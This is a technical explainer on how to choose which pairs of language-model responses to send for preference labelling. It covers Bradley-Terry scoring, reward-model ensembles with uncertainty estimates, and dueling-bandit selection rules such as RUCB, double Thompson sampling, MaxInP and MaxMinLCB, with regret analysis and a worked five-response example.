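# Choosing which response pairs to label for preference training: dueling bandits, uncertainty sampling and best-versus-worst selection

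## What is being selected, and what does the selector know?

A large language model first learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text. Developers then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. Much of this adjustment relies on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say comparisons are popular because they are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. This kind of training is broadly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the annotator is now often another language model.

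Each comparison yields a single bit of information, and expert labels cost money. Responses are easier to get. Thirty responses to one prompt make 435 possible pairs, so the developer needs a way to choose which pair to send to the annotator. By default, the developer randomly samples two responses from the model and sends them regardless of their content.

### The labelling loop

A more careful selector works in rounds.

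1. The developer takes a batch of prompts from a list.
2. One or more language models write several responses to each prompt. These form the prompt's candidate pool.
3. A reward model gives every candidate a score, together with an estimate of how far off the score might be.
4. A selection rule picks two candidates from each pool.
5. An annotator (a person, a language model acting as judge, or a simulator) compares the two.
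6. The developer adds the result to the data so far, updates the reward model, and goes back to step 1 with the next batch.

Because of step 6, early labels influence which labels the developer buys later. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues ran an early version of this loop at Google DeepMind (*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, 2024). Asghari, Chute and colleagues extended it there (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026), and Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues built a version at ETH Zurich for comparing many selection rules (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026).

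| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per batch | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Candidate pool | 100 responses from one fixed model, Gemini Nano | 16 responses from the current version of the model in training, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma | 30 responses, one from each of 30 models |
| Annotator | Simulator on top of Gemini Pro | Simulator on top of Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen 3 235B as judge |
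| Networks in the ensemble | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| Product of the loop | A reward model | A language model | A set of labelled pairs |

What counts as success depends on the last row. Dwaracherla and colleagues wanted a reward model that could pick the best of 100 responses, so a label was worth collecting if it improved that choice. Melikidze and colleagues use the reward model inside the loop only to help build the dataset. They then train new models on the finished set of pairs and judge each selection rule by how well those models perform.

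None of the three teams uses its selection rule to choose prompts. Dwaracherla and colleagues draw them at random from a public dataset, Asghari and colleagues go through a shuffled list, and Melikidze and colleagues collect exactly one comparison for every prompt. Choosing which prompts to label is a separate problem from choosing a pair within a prompt, and both 2026 papers leave it to future work. The subject here is the choice of pair. Suppose all thirty candidate responses answer an arithmetic question correctly and in nearly the same words. A procedure that chose prompts could skip this question and use the label on another, but a rule that chooses only pairs has to select two of these responses, even if comparing them would provide little information.

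### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which response won. To rank thirty candidates a selector needs numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

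$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of two gives 0.88 and a lead of four gives 0.98, so the label on a lopsided pair is nearly predictable.

The formula puts all responses on a single scale of quality, so it cannot represent annotators whose preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probabilities, so only the differences between scores of responses to the same prompt are meaningful. This is harmless when choosing a pair within a prompt, but it causes problems when measuring uncertainty.

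A reward model is a neural network that estimates the hidden scores. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Given $n$ labelled pairs, with $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each term measures how badly the network predicted one label. If the network already puts the winner a point ahead, the term is 0.31; if it puts the winner a point behind, the term is 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to the probability that the network had given to the wrong outcome. That is 0.27 for the winner a point ahead, 0.73 for the winner a point behind, and only 0.02 once the winner leads by four points.

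Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\lambda \log \rho_\theta(x,y^+) - \lambda \log \rho_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

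Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled pairs, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. Their ratio $\rho_\theta$ measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to that copy. (Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda$, but $\beta$ also has an unrelated use in confidence bounds.)

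The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the usual RLHF goal, which is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The best possible model for that goal has an exact formula, and solving it for the score gives $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels. Developers get one training stage instead of two and, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), steadier training.

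A DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, so both responses shape the trained model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO does not remove the need for a reward model in the labelling loop. Melikidze and colleagues train their final models with DPO but still use a reward model to decide which pairs to label.

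### A score and a margin of error

If a reward model gives a response a score of 2.7, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the model was trained on hundreds of labels for similar responses or on none.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a drawing that people might classify as a rabbit or a duck. A network gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. People may really split evenly, in which case more labels would leave the probabilities unchanged. Or everyone may see a rabbit and the network has had too little data, in which case a few more labels would correct them. Uncertainty that more labels would reduce is called *epistemic*, and randomness in the labels that would remain however many were collected is called *aleatoric*.

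In the Bradley-Terry model, the scores are fixed numbers and the label is a weighted coin flip based on them. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats all remaining uncertainty about a score as epistemic. This is a modelling choice, and some other researchers also add random noise to the scores.

A selector that uses epistemic uncertainty needs more than one estimate of each score. Osband and colleagues define an epistemic neural network as a network with an extra input, a randomly drawn index $z$. If the output changes with $z$, the change indicates uncertainty that data could resolve. The simplest case is an ensemble, where $z$ selects one of several networks.

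Twenty complete language models would be a very expensive ensemble, so the three teams replicate only the last part of the network. Melikidze and colleagues feed the prompt and response through a language model whose weights never change. They take the vector that its last layer produces at the final token, which serves as a numerical summary of the whole text, and pass that vector to 20 small networks, or heads. Each head has two layers of 128 units and outputs its own score. With $K$ heads, the mean is the response's score and the standard deviation is its spread:

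$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad s(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

The spread in the heads' scores can indicate a lack of relevant training data because each head starts from different random weights. Training moves the heads towards the same score differences on responses similar to those the annotator has already compared. It constrains their scores much less on unfamiliar responses, so those scores stay scattered.

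This scatter can disappear, though, because heads that train on the same labels can converge everywhere, even where there are no labels. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes an extreme case in which an ensemble trained only on rewards of zero may learn to predict zero for every situation. To prevent this, Melikidze and colleagues anchor each head to its random starting weights by adding a penalty $\zeta\,\lVert\phi_k-\tilde\phi_k\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\phi_k$ are the current weights of head $k$, $\tilde\phi_k$ are its starting weights, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each head then stays near its starting weights except where moving away helps it fit the labels.

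This method has an exact justification for linear models with normally distributed noise. Osband and colleagues prove that the members are samples from the correct Bayesian posterior (the range of beliefs that the data leave open) if each one takes a random draw from the prior (the range of beliefs before any data), trains on labels with fresh noise, and is penalized for moving away from its draw.

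The losses in Dwaracherla et al. and Melikidze et al. omit the fresh noise, so every head trains on the same labels. In the linear case, this makes the ensemble overconfident. If the data should shrink the variance of a weight from 1 to 0.1, an anchored ensemble without the noise shrinks it to 0.01. That exact figure can't be assumed to hold for neural networks, which are not linear, but the ensemble's spread is probably still more trustworthy as a rough ordering of responses from familiar to unfamiliar than as a margin of error in points.

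Melikidze and colleagues weaken the anchor as labels accumulate, multiplying its strength by 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 each round, depending on the selection rule and the kind of model they mean to train. Sixty thousand prompts take more than 900 rounds. After 900 rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 41 per cent of the original strength, and a factor of 0.99 leaves about 0.01 per cent. Asghari and colleagues instead add to each head a second random network that they never train. In reinforcement learning experiments, Osband and colleagues found that such fixed networks worked better than a penalty on the weights.

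A second penalty deals with the arbitrary constant that can be added to Bradley-Terry scores without changing their predictions. If one head scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 5 and 4, both give the first response a 73 per cent chance of winning, so a label for this pair can't favour one head over the other. Yet each response's score has a standard deviation of 2.1 across the heads, which wrongly suggests high uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues therefore penalise the square of $r_k(x,y^+) + r_k(x,y^-)$, which reduces this spread by pulling both heads towards scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

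From the mean and the spread come the confidence bounds, the highest and lowest scores that the selector treats as plausible:

$$\overline{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta\, s(x,y), \qquad \underline{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, s(x,y)$$

The multiplier $\beta$ sets how cautious the bounds are. Melikidze and colleagues tried 1 and 2 and kept whichever worked better for each rule. Bounds on scores then give bounds on the probability that one response beats another. The most favourable case for $y$ sets its highest plausible score against its rival's lowest, and the least favourable case does the reverse:

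$$\overline{p}(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\overline{r}(x,y)-\underline{r}(x,y')\big), \qquad \underline{p}(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\underline{r}(x,y)-\overline{r}(x,y')\big)$$

These bounds pair the highest score for one response with the lowest score for the other, even when no single head produces both. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues avoid this by computing a preference probability from each head and taking the variance of those probabilities. When one head gives the two responses scores of 2 and 1 and another gives them 5 and 4, the variance is zero but the bounds are wide.

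### How researchers check the estimates

A reward model can order responses well and still have a useless spread, so the spread needs its own test. The standard measure of a probabilistic forecast is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual label. On a single label, the log-loss cannot distinguish ignorance from ambiguity, because both lead to a forecast of 50 per cent for the rabbit-or-duck drawing.

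Osband and colleagues instead score forecasts of several labels at once. When two people are asked about the same drawing, a network whose output encodes ambiguity gives 25 per cent to each of the four combinations of answers. A network whose output encodes ignorance gives 50 per cent to two rabbits, 50 per cent to two ducks, and nothing to a split. If everyone in fact sees a rabbit, the joint log-loss is 1.39 for the forecast of ambiguity and 0.69 for the forecast of ignorance. If the two people disagreed, the loss for the forecast of ignorance would be infinite. Osband and colleagues also prove that a network with a low loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a low joint loss guarantees decisions close to the best available.

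The joint test needs an adjustment for language models. Two random prompts are usually so unrelated that a label on one gives almost no information about the other, so a joint forecast over them is not a useful test. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore drew two queries at a time, built a longer list by sampling repeatedly from those two, and computed the joint loss on the list. After 40,000 training queries, their ensemble and an ordinary single-score reward model had similar losses on single labels, but the ensemble's joint loss was far lower. They call this a sanity check, which seems right, because it shows that the ensemble's spread carries information but not that this information is enough to choose good pairs.

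Yang and colleagues, a group that shares several members with the *ActiveUltraFeedback* team, ran a broader comparison. They tested four ways of producing a score with a spread:

- an ensemble of small heads on a fixed language model;
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter every layer of the language model;
- a DPO-trained model that switches off random units on each pass, so that repeated passes give different scores;
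- a single linear head with a Bayesian formula for its uncertainty.

They trained each on three preference datasets and evaluated it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. A prediction counted as confident when the two responses' score intervals did not overlap. The main measure rewarded confident predictions that were right and penalised those that were wrong.

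The Bayesian linear head came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback, the source of Melikidze and colleagues' main set of prompts. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads on a fixed language model did well when that model was already a reward model, but worse than the adapters and the random switching when it was a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

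They also measured calibration, meaning whether pairs with a forecast of 70 per cent come out that way about 70 per cent of the time. On the two model sizes they examined closely, all four methods had errors below 0.1 for the probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds. The result for the bounds is weaker than it looks, because the measure penalises only bounds that exclude the observed frequency. A method that gave bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would get a perfect score.

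Yang and colleagues did not train any language models on pairs chosen with the help of these estimates, so their work does not show how much a better spread would improve the resulting data. Their finding about starting models is still relevant to the labelling loop. Melikidze and colleagues put their 20 heads on top of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which was trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Their loop begins with no labels of its own, but its selector starts with detailed information about which responses people tend to prefer. Their counts of how few labels a rule needed exclude those 26 million pairs.

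### Five responses to one prompt

For example, suppose an ensemble has produced the means and spreads below for a pool of five candidate responses. With $\beta = 1$, each bound is the mean plus or minus one spread.

| Response | Mean score | Spread | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| B | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
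| E | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

A has the highest mean and a narrow interval. B's mean is slightly lower, but its upper bound is the highest in the pool, so B may be the best response. C is reliably middling and E is reliably bad. D's quality is unknown, since its interval runs from about the level of E to somewhat above C.

Five responses make ten pairs. The intervals do not overlap in six of these pairs, so Yang and colleagues would count the predicted order as confident. The intervals do overlap in the other four, which are A with B, B with D, C with D, and D with E.

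The Bradley-Terry formula uses the scores to predict how likely an annotator is to prefer one response to another. Using the mean scores, A has a 57 per cent chance of beating B, with a lower bound of $\sigma(2.7-3.5)$, or 31 per cent, and an upper bound of $\sigma(3.3-1.9)$, or 80 per cent. The same calculation gives A a 98 per cent chance of beating E, with bounds of 97 and 99 per cent.

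## How do dueling bandits choose two responses to compare?

One way to choose among those ten pairs is to look for the best response while showing people as few poor ones as possible. This aim comes from bandit problems, which are named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In the ordinary version, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and tries to maximize its total reward without knowing in advance which option is best.

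In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009), the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins, not a payoff for either. The motivating example is a search engine newly installed on a customer's internal network, with $K$ built-in ways of ranking documents. Users can't easily put a number on the quality of a ranking, but the engine can mix the results of two rankings on one page and record which ranking's results people click. Each comparison is also somebody's real search, so trying out a poor ranking gives that person worse results.

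In their model, option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability $p_{ij}$, and the outcomes of different rounds are independent. The learner may also compare an option with itself, which matters even though it sounds pointless.

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before each choice, and the best option can depend on it. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, describe the goal as finding a policy that maps each context to options that typically win in that context. Melikidze and colleagues treat labelling this way, with the prompt as the context, the candidate pool as the set of options, and the annotator's label as the outcome.

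Dueling bandits fit this setting imperfectly because each prompt in Melikidze and colleagues' loop gets only one comparison, whereas a search engine can compare the same $K$ rankings thousands of times. To choose a pair from a new pool of responses, the selector must therefore rely on the reward model, which is trained on labels from other prompts.

### Regret

Regret measures how far the options shown fall short of the best one available. Let $y^\ast$ be the best response in the pool for prompt $x$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two responses that the selector sends to the annotator. Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, give two definitions for a single round:

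$$\text{average regret} = r(x,y^\ast) - \frac{r(x,y_1)+r(x,y_2)}{2}, \qquad \text{weak regret} = r(x,y^\ast) - \max\{r(x,y_1),\, r(x,y_2)\}$$

Yue and colleagues used win probabilities instead of scores. Their strong regret adds up the amounts by which the best option's chance of beating each chosen option exceeds one half, and their weak regret keeps only the smaller amount. Later papers usually halve the strong version, which makes it an average:

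$$\frac{P(y^\ast \succ y_1) + P(y^\ast \succ y_2) - 1}{2}$$

In *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, Saha (2021) shows that measuring regret in points or in probabilities makes little difference to the theory. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the regret in probabilities is between 0.09 and 0.5 times the regret in points. Over a wider range of scores the two can diverge, because responses four and ten points behind the best both lose to it almost every time.

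A learner's total regret is the sum over all $T$ rounds. Researchers look for rules whose total grows more slowly than $T$, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. For average regret, this requires both responses to be good, as we can see by splitting it in two:

$$r(x,y^\ast) - \frac{r(x,y_1)+r(x,y_2)}{2} = \frac{r(x,y^\ast)-r(x,y_1)}{2} + \frac{r(x,y^\ast)-r(x,y_2)}{2}$$

Neither term can be negative, so an excellent $y_1$ cannot make up for a poor $y_2$. If a pair's average regret is below 0.1, each response is within 0.2 points of the best.

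Here are four possible choices from the pool of five responses, if we treat the mean scores as the true ones.

| Pair shown | Average regret, in points | Weak regret, in points | Average regret, in win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A and E | 2.0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| D and E | 3.25 | 2.5 | 0.45 |

Comparing A with itself is the only choice with zero average regret. Yue and colleagues' solution explores until it has settled on a winner, then compares that winner with itself for all remaining rounds. This gives every search engine user the best ranking, but asking an annotator to compare a response with itself would waste a label.

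Weak regret is much more permissive, since A can appear with any other response without adding regret. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) prove that a rule called Winner Stays keeps total expected weak regret below a limit that does not grow with the number of rounds. For $N$ options the limit is of order $N^2$, or $N \log N$ if the options have a total order. In *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Carpentier and colleagues also study weak regret, assuming only that one option beats every other more than half the time. The rules that researchers have tried on language models mostly come from work on average regret, so they steer both choices towards the top of the pool.

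### Rules that count wins

The early rules keep a table of how often each option has beaten each other option. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, assume that there is a *Condorcet winner*, which is an option that beats every other with probability above one half. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ has beaten $j$, their optimistic estimate of $i$'s chance against $j$ in round $t$ is

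$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}}$$

with $u_{ii} = 1/2$. The fraction is $i$'s record so far. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the two options meet more often, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Each round of relative upper confidence bound (RUCB) then goes as follows.

1. Keep as potential champions all options with $u_{ij} \geq 1/2$ against every rival $j$.
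2. Pick one of them at random as the champion, $c$. (If none qualifies, pick any option at random.)
3. Choose as challenger the option $d$ with the highest $u_{dc}$, meaning the option with the best optimistic chance of beating the champion.
4. Compare $c$ with $d$ and update the table.

RUCB pairs the champion with itself only when no rival's optimistic chance of beating it is above one half. It therefore avoids these uninformative comparisons until the winner is nearly certain.

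The bonus shrinks slowly. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the setting Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, an option that wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with a rival is still a potential champion at round 1,000 unless the two have been compared at least about 350 times. Their simulations compared 16, 32 or 64 document rankings for up to 4.5 million rounds, and RUCB accumulated five to ten times less regret than the strongest earlier method they tested. If a pool of responses has no comparisons yet, the formula treats them all alike and RUCB would pick a random pair, so with only one label per prompt its choices would always be random.

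*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) replaces much of the optimism with random sampling. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws a random guess of the unknown quantities from the learner's current beliefs, then acts as if the guess were true. If those beliefs give an option a 30 per cent chance of being the best, the learner picks it about 30 per cent of the time. A duel needs two options, so double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws two guesses.

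1. Use the RUCB estimates to count how many rivals each option could plausibly beat, and keep only the options with the highest count.
2. For every pair, draw a win probability $\theta_{ij}$ from the distribution $\text{Beta}(w_{ij}+1,\, w_{ji}+1)$, which covers the values that fit the record so far. Pick the option from step 1 that beats the most rivals under these draws.
3. Draw new win probabilities for every option against the one just picked, with its chance against itself fixed at one half. Choose the option with the highest draw, but skip any option that has already shown with confidence that it beats the first pick.
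4. Compare the two and update the table.

Wu and Liu use an extreme case to explain why step 1 is necessary. Suppose option 1 beats every other option with probability 0.501, while option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 and always beats the rest. In a random draw, option 1 appears to beat only about half its rivals, and option 2 nearly all of them. Without step 1, the learner could keep picking option 2 for a very long time.

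The version for language models is simpler. Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted DTS to reward-model training, and Melikidze and colleagues use it as one of their selection rules. They describe it as drawing two independent sets of scores, $\tilde r^{(1)}$ and $\tilde r^{(2)}$, and taking the best response under each:

$$y_1 = \arg\max_{y}\ \tilde r^{(1)}(x,y), \qquad y_2 = \arg\max_{y}\ \tilde r^{(2)}(x,y)$$

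This simplified version leaves out the table of wins and the elimination steps. Dropping step 1 seems harmless here, because Wu and Liu's extreme case can't arise under Bradley-Terry. If option 1 leads options 2 and 3 by the same tiny margin, then options 2 and 3 have equal scores, so option 2 can't always beat option 3. But Wu and Liu proved their regret bound for the original procedure, so it may not apply to the simplified one.

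### Rules that learn across prompts

To choose well from an unseen pool, a selector must apply old labels to new responses. Saha assumes that a list of $d$ numbers, $\varphi(x,y)$, describes each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and that the response's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \varphi(x,y)$. The weights $\theta$ are the same for all prompts, so a label on one prompt helps estimate the scores of responses to others.

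For a pair of responses, let $z = \varphi(x,y) - \varphi(x,y')$ be the difference between their descriptions. Saha measures the uncertainty about the pair as

$$\lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \sum_{s} z_s z_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over all earlier comparisons. Suppose one of the numbers is length. If many earlier pairs differed in length, the learner already has a good estimate of the weight on length, and a new pair that differs only in length has low uncertainty. If no earlier pair differed in the use of examples, a pair that does has high uncertainty.

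Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), works like this.

1. Label randomly chosen pairs for an initial period, so that $V$ covers every direction.
2. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ to all the labels so far.
3. Build a set of promising responses. A response $y$ belongs to it if $\hat\theta^\top z + \eta \lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}} > 0$ against every rival $y'$, so that it could still plausibly beat each of them. The constant $\eta$ sets the width of the margin.
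4. From this set only, pick the pair with the largest $\lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}}$.
5. Get the label and update $V$.

MaxInP therefore looks for the most uncertain pair only among responses that could still be the best in the pool. (Melikidze and colleagues credit their infomax rule to Saha, but it searches the whole pool regardless of predicted quality.)

The regret bound depends on this restriction. A response is in the promising set only if its estimated shortfall against the best response is no larger than the margin $\eta \lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}}$. The estimate may be off by up to the same amount, so the true shortfall is at most twice the margin. As long as the bounds hold, the best response is also in the set. The algorithm picks the most uncertain pair in the set, so no promising response can fall short of the best by more than twice that pair's margin. Comparisons shrink these margins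 over time, and regret shrinks with them. Without the restriction, the algorithm might keep showing a response that was clearly bad but whose exact quality was still uncertain, and this argument would fail.

Saha also explains why an ordinary bandit algorithm can't replace a dueling bandit algorithm. If we treated each pair as a single option and a win for its first response as the payoff, the algorithm would learn to pair the best response with the worst, because that pair has the highest chance of a win. Its regret would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

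Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, choose the two options together. Their rule, MaxMinLCB, imagines a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower replies knowing the leader's move. The leader wants a response with a high worst-case chance of winning, and the follower wants the rival that makes that chance as low as possible. Melikidze and colleagues write the rule as

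$$y_1 = \arg\max_{y}\ \min_{y' \neq y}\ \underline{p}(y \succ y'), \qquad y_2 = \arg\min_{y' \neq y_1}\ \underline{p}(y_1 \succ y')$$

The lower bound on $y_1$'s chance of winning equals one minus the upper bound on $y_2$'s chance, so the leader chooses $y_1$ using a pessimistic estimate and the follower chooses $y_2$ using an optimistic one. RUCB picks its challenger the way the follower picks $y_2$, but it draws its champion at random from the plausible ones. MaxMinLCB instead scores each response by its lowest lower bound against any rival and picks the response with the highest score.

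In the original game the follower may copy the leader, which gives a win probability of one half. When the bounds are tight enough, both players choose the best option and regret falls to zero. Melikidze and colleagues require two different responses. They also compute the bounds from a separate margin for each response, so the follower simply chooses the remaining response with the highest upper bound. Pásztor and colleagues use a margin for each pair, so their version can account for two similar responses probably having similar scores.

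Pásztor and colleagues tested MaxMinLCB on seven standard optimisation functions and on a restaurant task built from Yelp reviews, with 275 restaurants and 20 users. All the rules used the same confidence bounds, so they differed only in how they chose pairs. On the Yelp task, MaxMinLCB had a total regret of 175, against 199 for the runner-up, MultiSBM, 214 for RUCB and 409 for MaxInP. Across all eight problems, MaxMinLCB had the lowest average regret on four, mostly the more irregular ones, so the results are more mixed than the researchers' claim that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. MaxInP had the highest average regret on six, probably because it explores for longer.

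Verma, Dai and colleagues replace Saha's weighted sum with a neural network $h$. Their rule picks the first response greedily and the second optimistically:

$$y_1 = \arg\max_{y}\ h(x,y), \qquad y_2 = \arg\max_{y}\ \big[\,h(x,y) + \nu\,\sigma(y,y_1)\,\big]$$

Here $\sigma(y,y_1)$ is an uncertainty like Saha's $\lVert z \rVert_{V^{-1}}$, not the sigmoid. It is computed by describing each response by how the network's output would change if each of the network's starting weights changed slightly. The uncertainty is large when $y$ differs from $y_1$ in ways that earlier comparisons have not covered, and $\nu$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The second response therefore scores well, differs from the first, or both. A Thompson-sampling variant draws a random score advantage over $y_1$ for each response and picks the response with the highest draw.

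### What the guarantees assume

Each rule has a proven limit on its total average regret after $T$ rounds. The table leaves out constants and, in the last three rows, logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Main assumptions | Regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|---|
| RUCB | $K$ fixed options, one of which beats every other more than half the time | $K \log T$ |
| DTS (original) | $K$ fixed options, no two of them evenly matched | $K^2 \log T$ |
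| MaxInP | Bradley-Terry; scores linear in $d$ known features; pools drawn at random from one distribution | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| MaxMinLCB | Bradley-Terry; a score function of limited complexity under a known measure of similarity (a kernel) | $\gamma_T \sqrt{T}$ |
| Neural dueling bandits | Bradley-Terry; bounded scores; a sufficiently wide network | $\tilde d \sqrt{T}$ |

Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB's regret grows logarithmically. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives the later $K \log T$ result and notes that no algorithm can improve on that order. Wu and Liu measure regret by the share of rivals that an option beats. They prove a tighter bound for DTS, $K \log T + K^2 \log\log T$, when there is a Condorcet winner and a further condition rules out certain ties.

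The logarithmic limits for RUCB and DTS grow much more slowly than the square-root limits, but they contain constants that become enormous when two options are nearly equal. The assumption that no two options are evenly matched also fails for a pool of near-identical answers. The square-root limits don't require a gap between the best response and the next best.

In the square-root limits, $d$, $\gamma_T$ and $\tilde d$ all measure how complicated the score function might be. $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ comparisons could give about the function, and $\tilde d$ is a similar measure for the network. Both can grow with $T$. Verma, Dai and colleagues point out that their limit is useful only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For linear scores, Saha gives a more elaborate algorithm with a limit of $\sqrt{dT}$ and proves that no algorithm can improve on that limit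 by more than logarithmic factors, but the simpler MaxInP often did better in Saha's experiments.

The hidden constants can be large here too. The limits for MaxInP and the neural rule include a factor $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the score differences that can occur. This factor grows with the largest possible difference, because a nearly predictable label gives little information about the size of the difference. It is about 10 if scores differ by at most two points, and about 57 if they can differ by four, as A and E do.

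None of these proofs covers the loops that train language models. The proofs require bounds that contain the truth with a known probability, and an ensemble's bounds have no such guarantee. They also assume that the learner updates its estimates after every label, whereas Melikidze and colleagues update theirs only after each batch. In addition, Pásztor and colleagues proved their limit for a version of MaxMinLCB in which both players choose only from options that could still be the best. They dropped this restriction in their experiments and conjecture that a similar limit holds without it. I would take the guarantees as a reason to expect these rules to find good responses, but I wouldn't use them to predict how many labels the rules will need.

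### The rules on the five responses

We can apply the rules to the example by replacing each rule's own bounds with the ensemble's. With $\beta = 1$, every rule selects A and B for the annotator to compare.

MaxMinLCB first looks for the response whose lowest lower bound against any other response is highest. A's lowest bound is 31 per cent, against B. B's is 20 per cent, against A, and those of C, D and E are 10 per cent or less. The leader therefore picks A, and the follower picks B because A's lower bound is lowest against it.

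For DTS, suppose each guess is drawn uniformly between a response's lower and upper bounds. A's guess is never below 2.7, and C, D and E can't score above 2.0, so only A or B can have the highest guess. B has it with probability 0.31. Two independent rounds of guesses select A twice 47 per cent of the time, B twice 10 per cent, and one of each 43 per cent. If the selector redraws until it has two different responses, the pair is always A and B.

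Under RUCB and MaxInP, only A and B could still be the best, so they are the only pair to compare. The neural rule picks A because it has the highest mean, then B because no other response has a higher optimistic score.

None of the rules chooses D for labeling, despite its wide interval, because D's upper bound is well below A's lower bound. Finding the best response doesn't require a more precise estimate of D's score.

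With a more cautious setting of $\beta = 2$, D's upper bound rises to 3.5 and A's lower bound falls to 2.4, so D might be the best after all.

| Rule | Pair with $\beta = 1$ | Pair with $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| RUCB | A and B | A and B with probability 2/3, B and D with probability 1/3 |
| DTS, uniform draws | A and B | Usually A and B; D comes top in about 5 per cent of single draws |
| MaxInP | A and B | B and D |
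| MaxMinLCB | A and B | A and B |
| Neural, optimistic version | A and B | A and B |

MaxInP is affected most, because D belongs to the most uncertain pair once it enters the promising set. MaxMinLCB and the neural rule still choose A and B, since B's upper bound is higher than D's. The choice of $\beta$ can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

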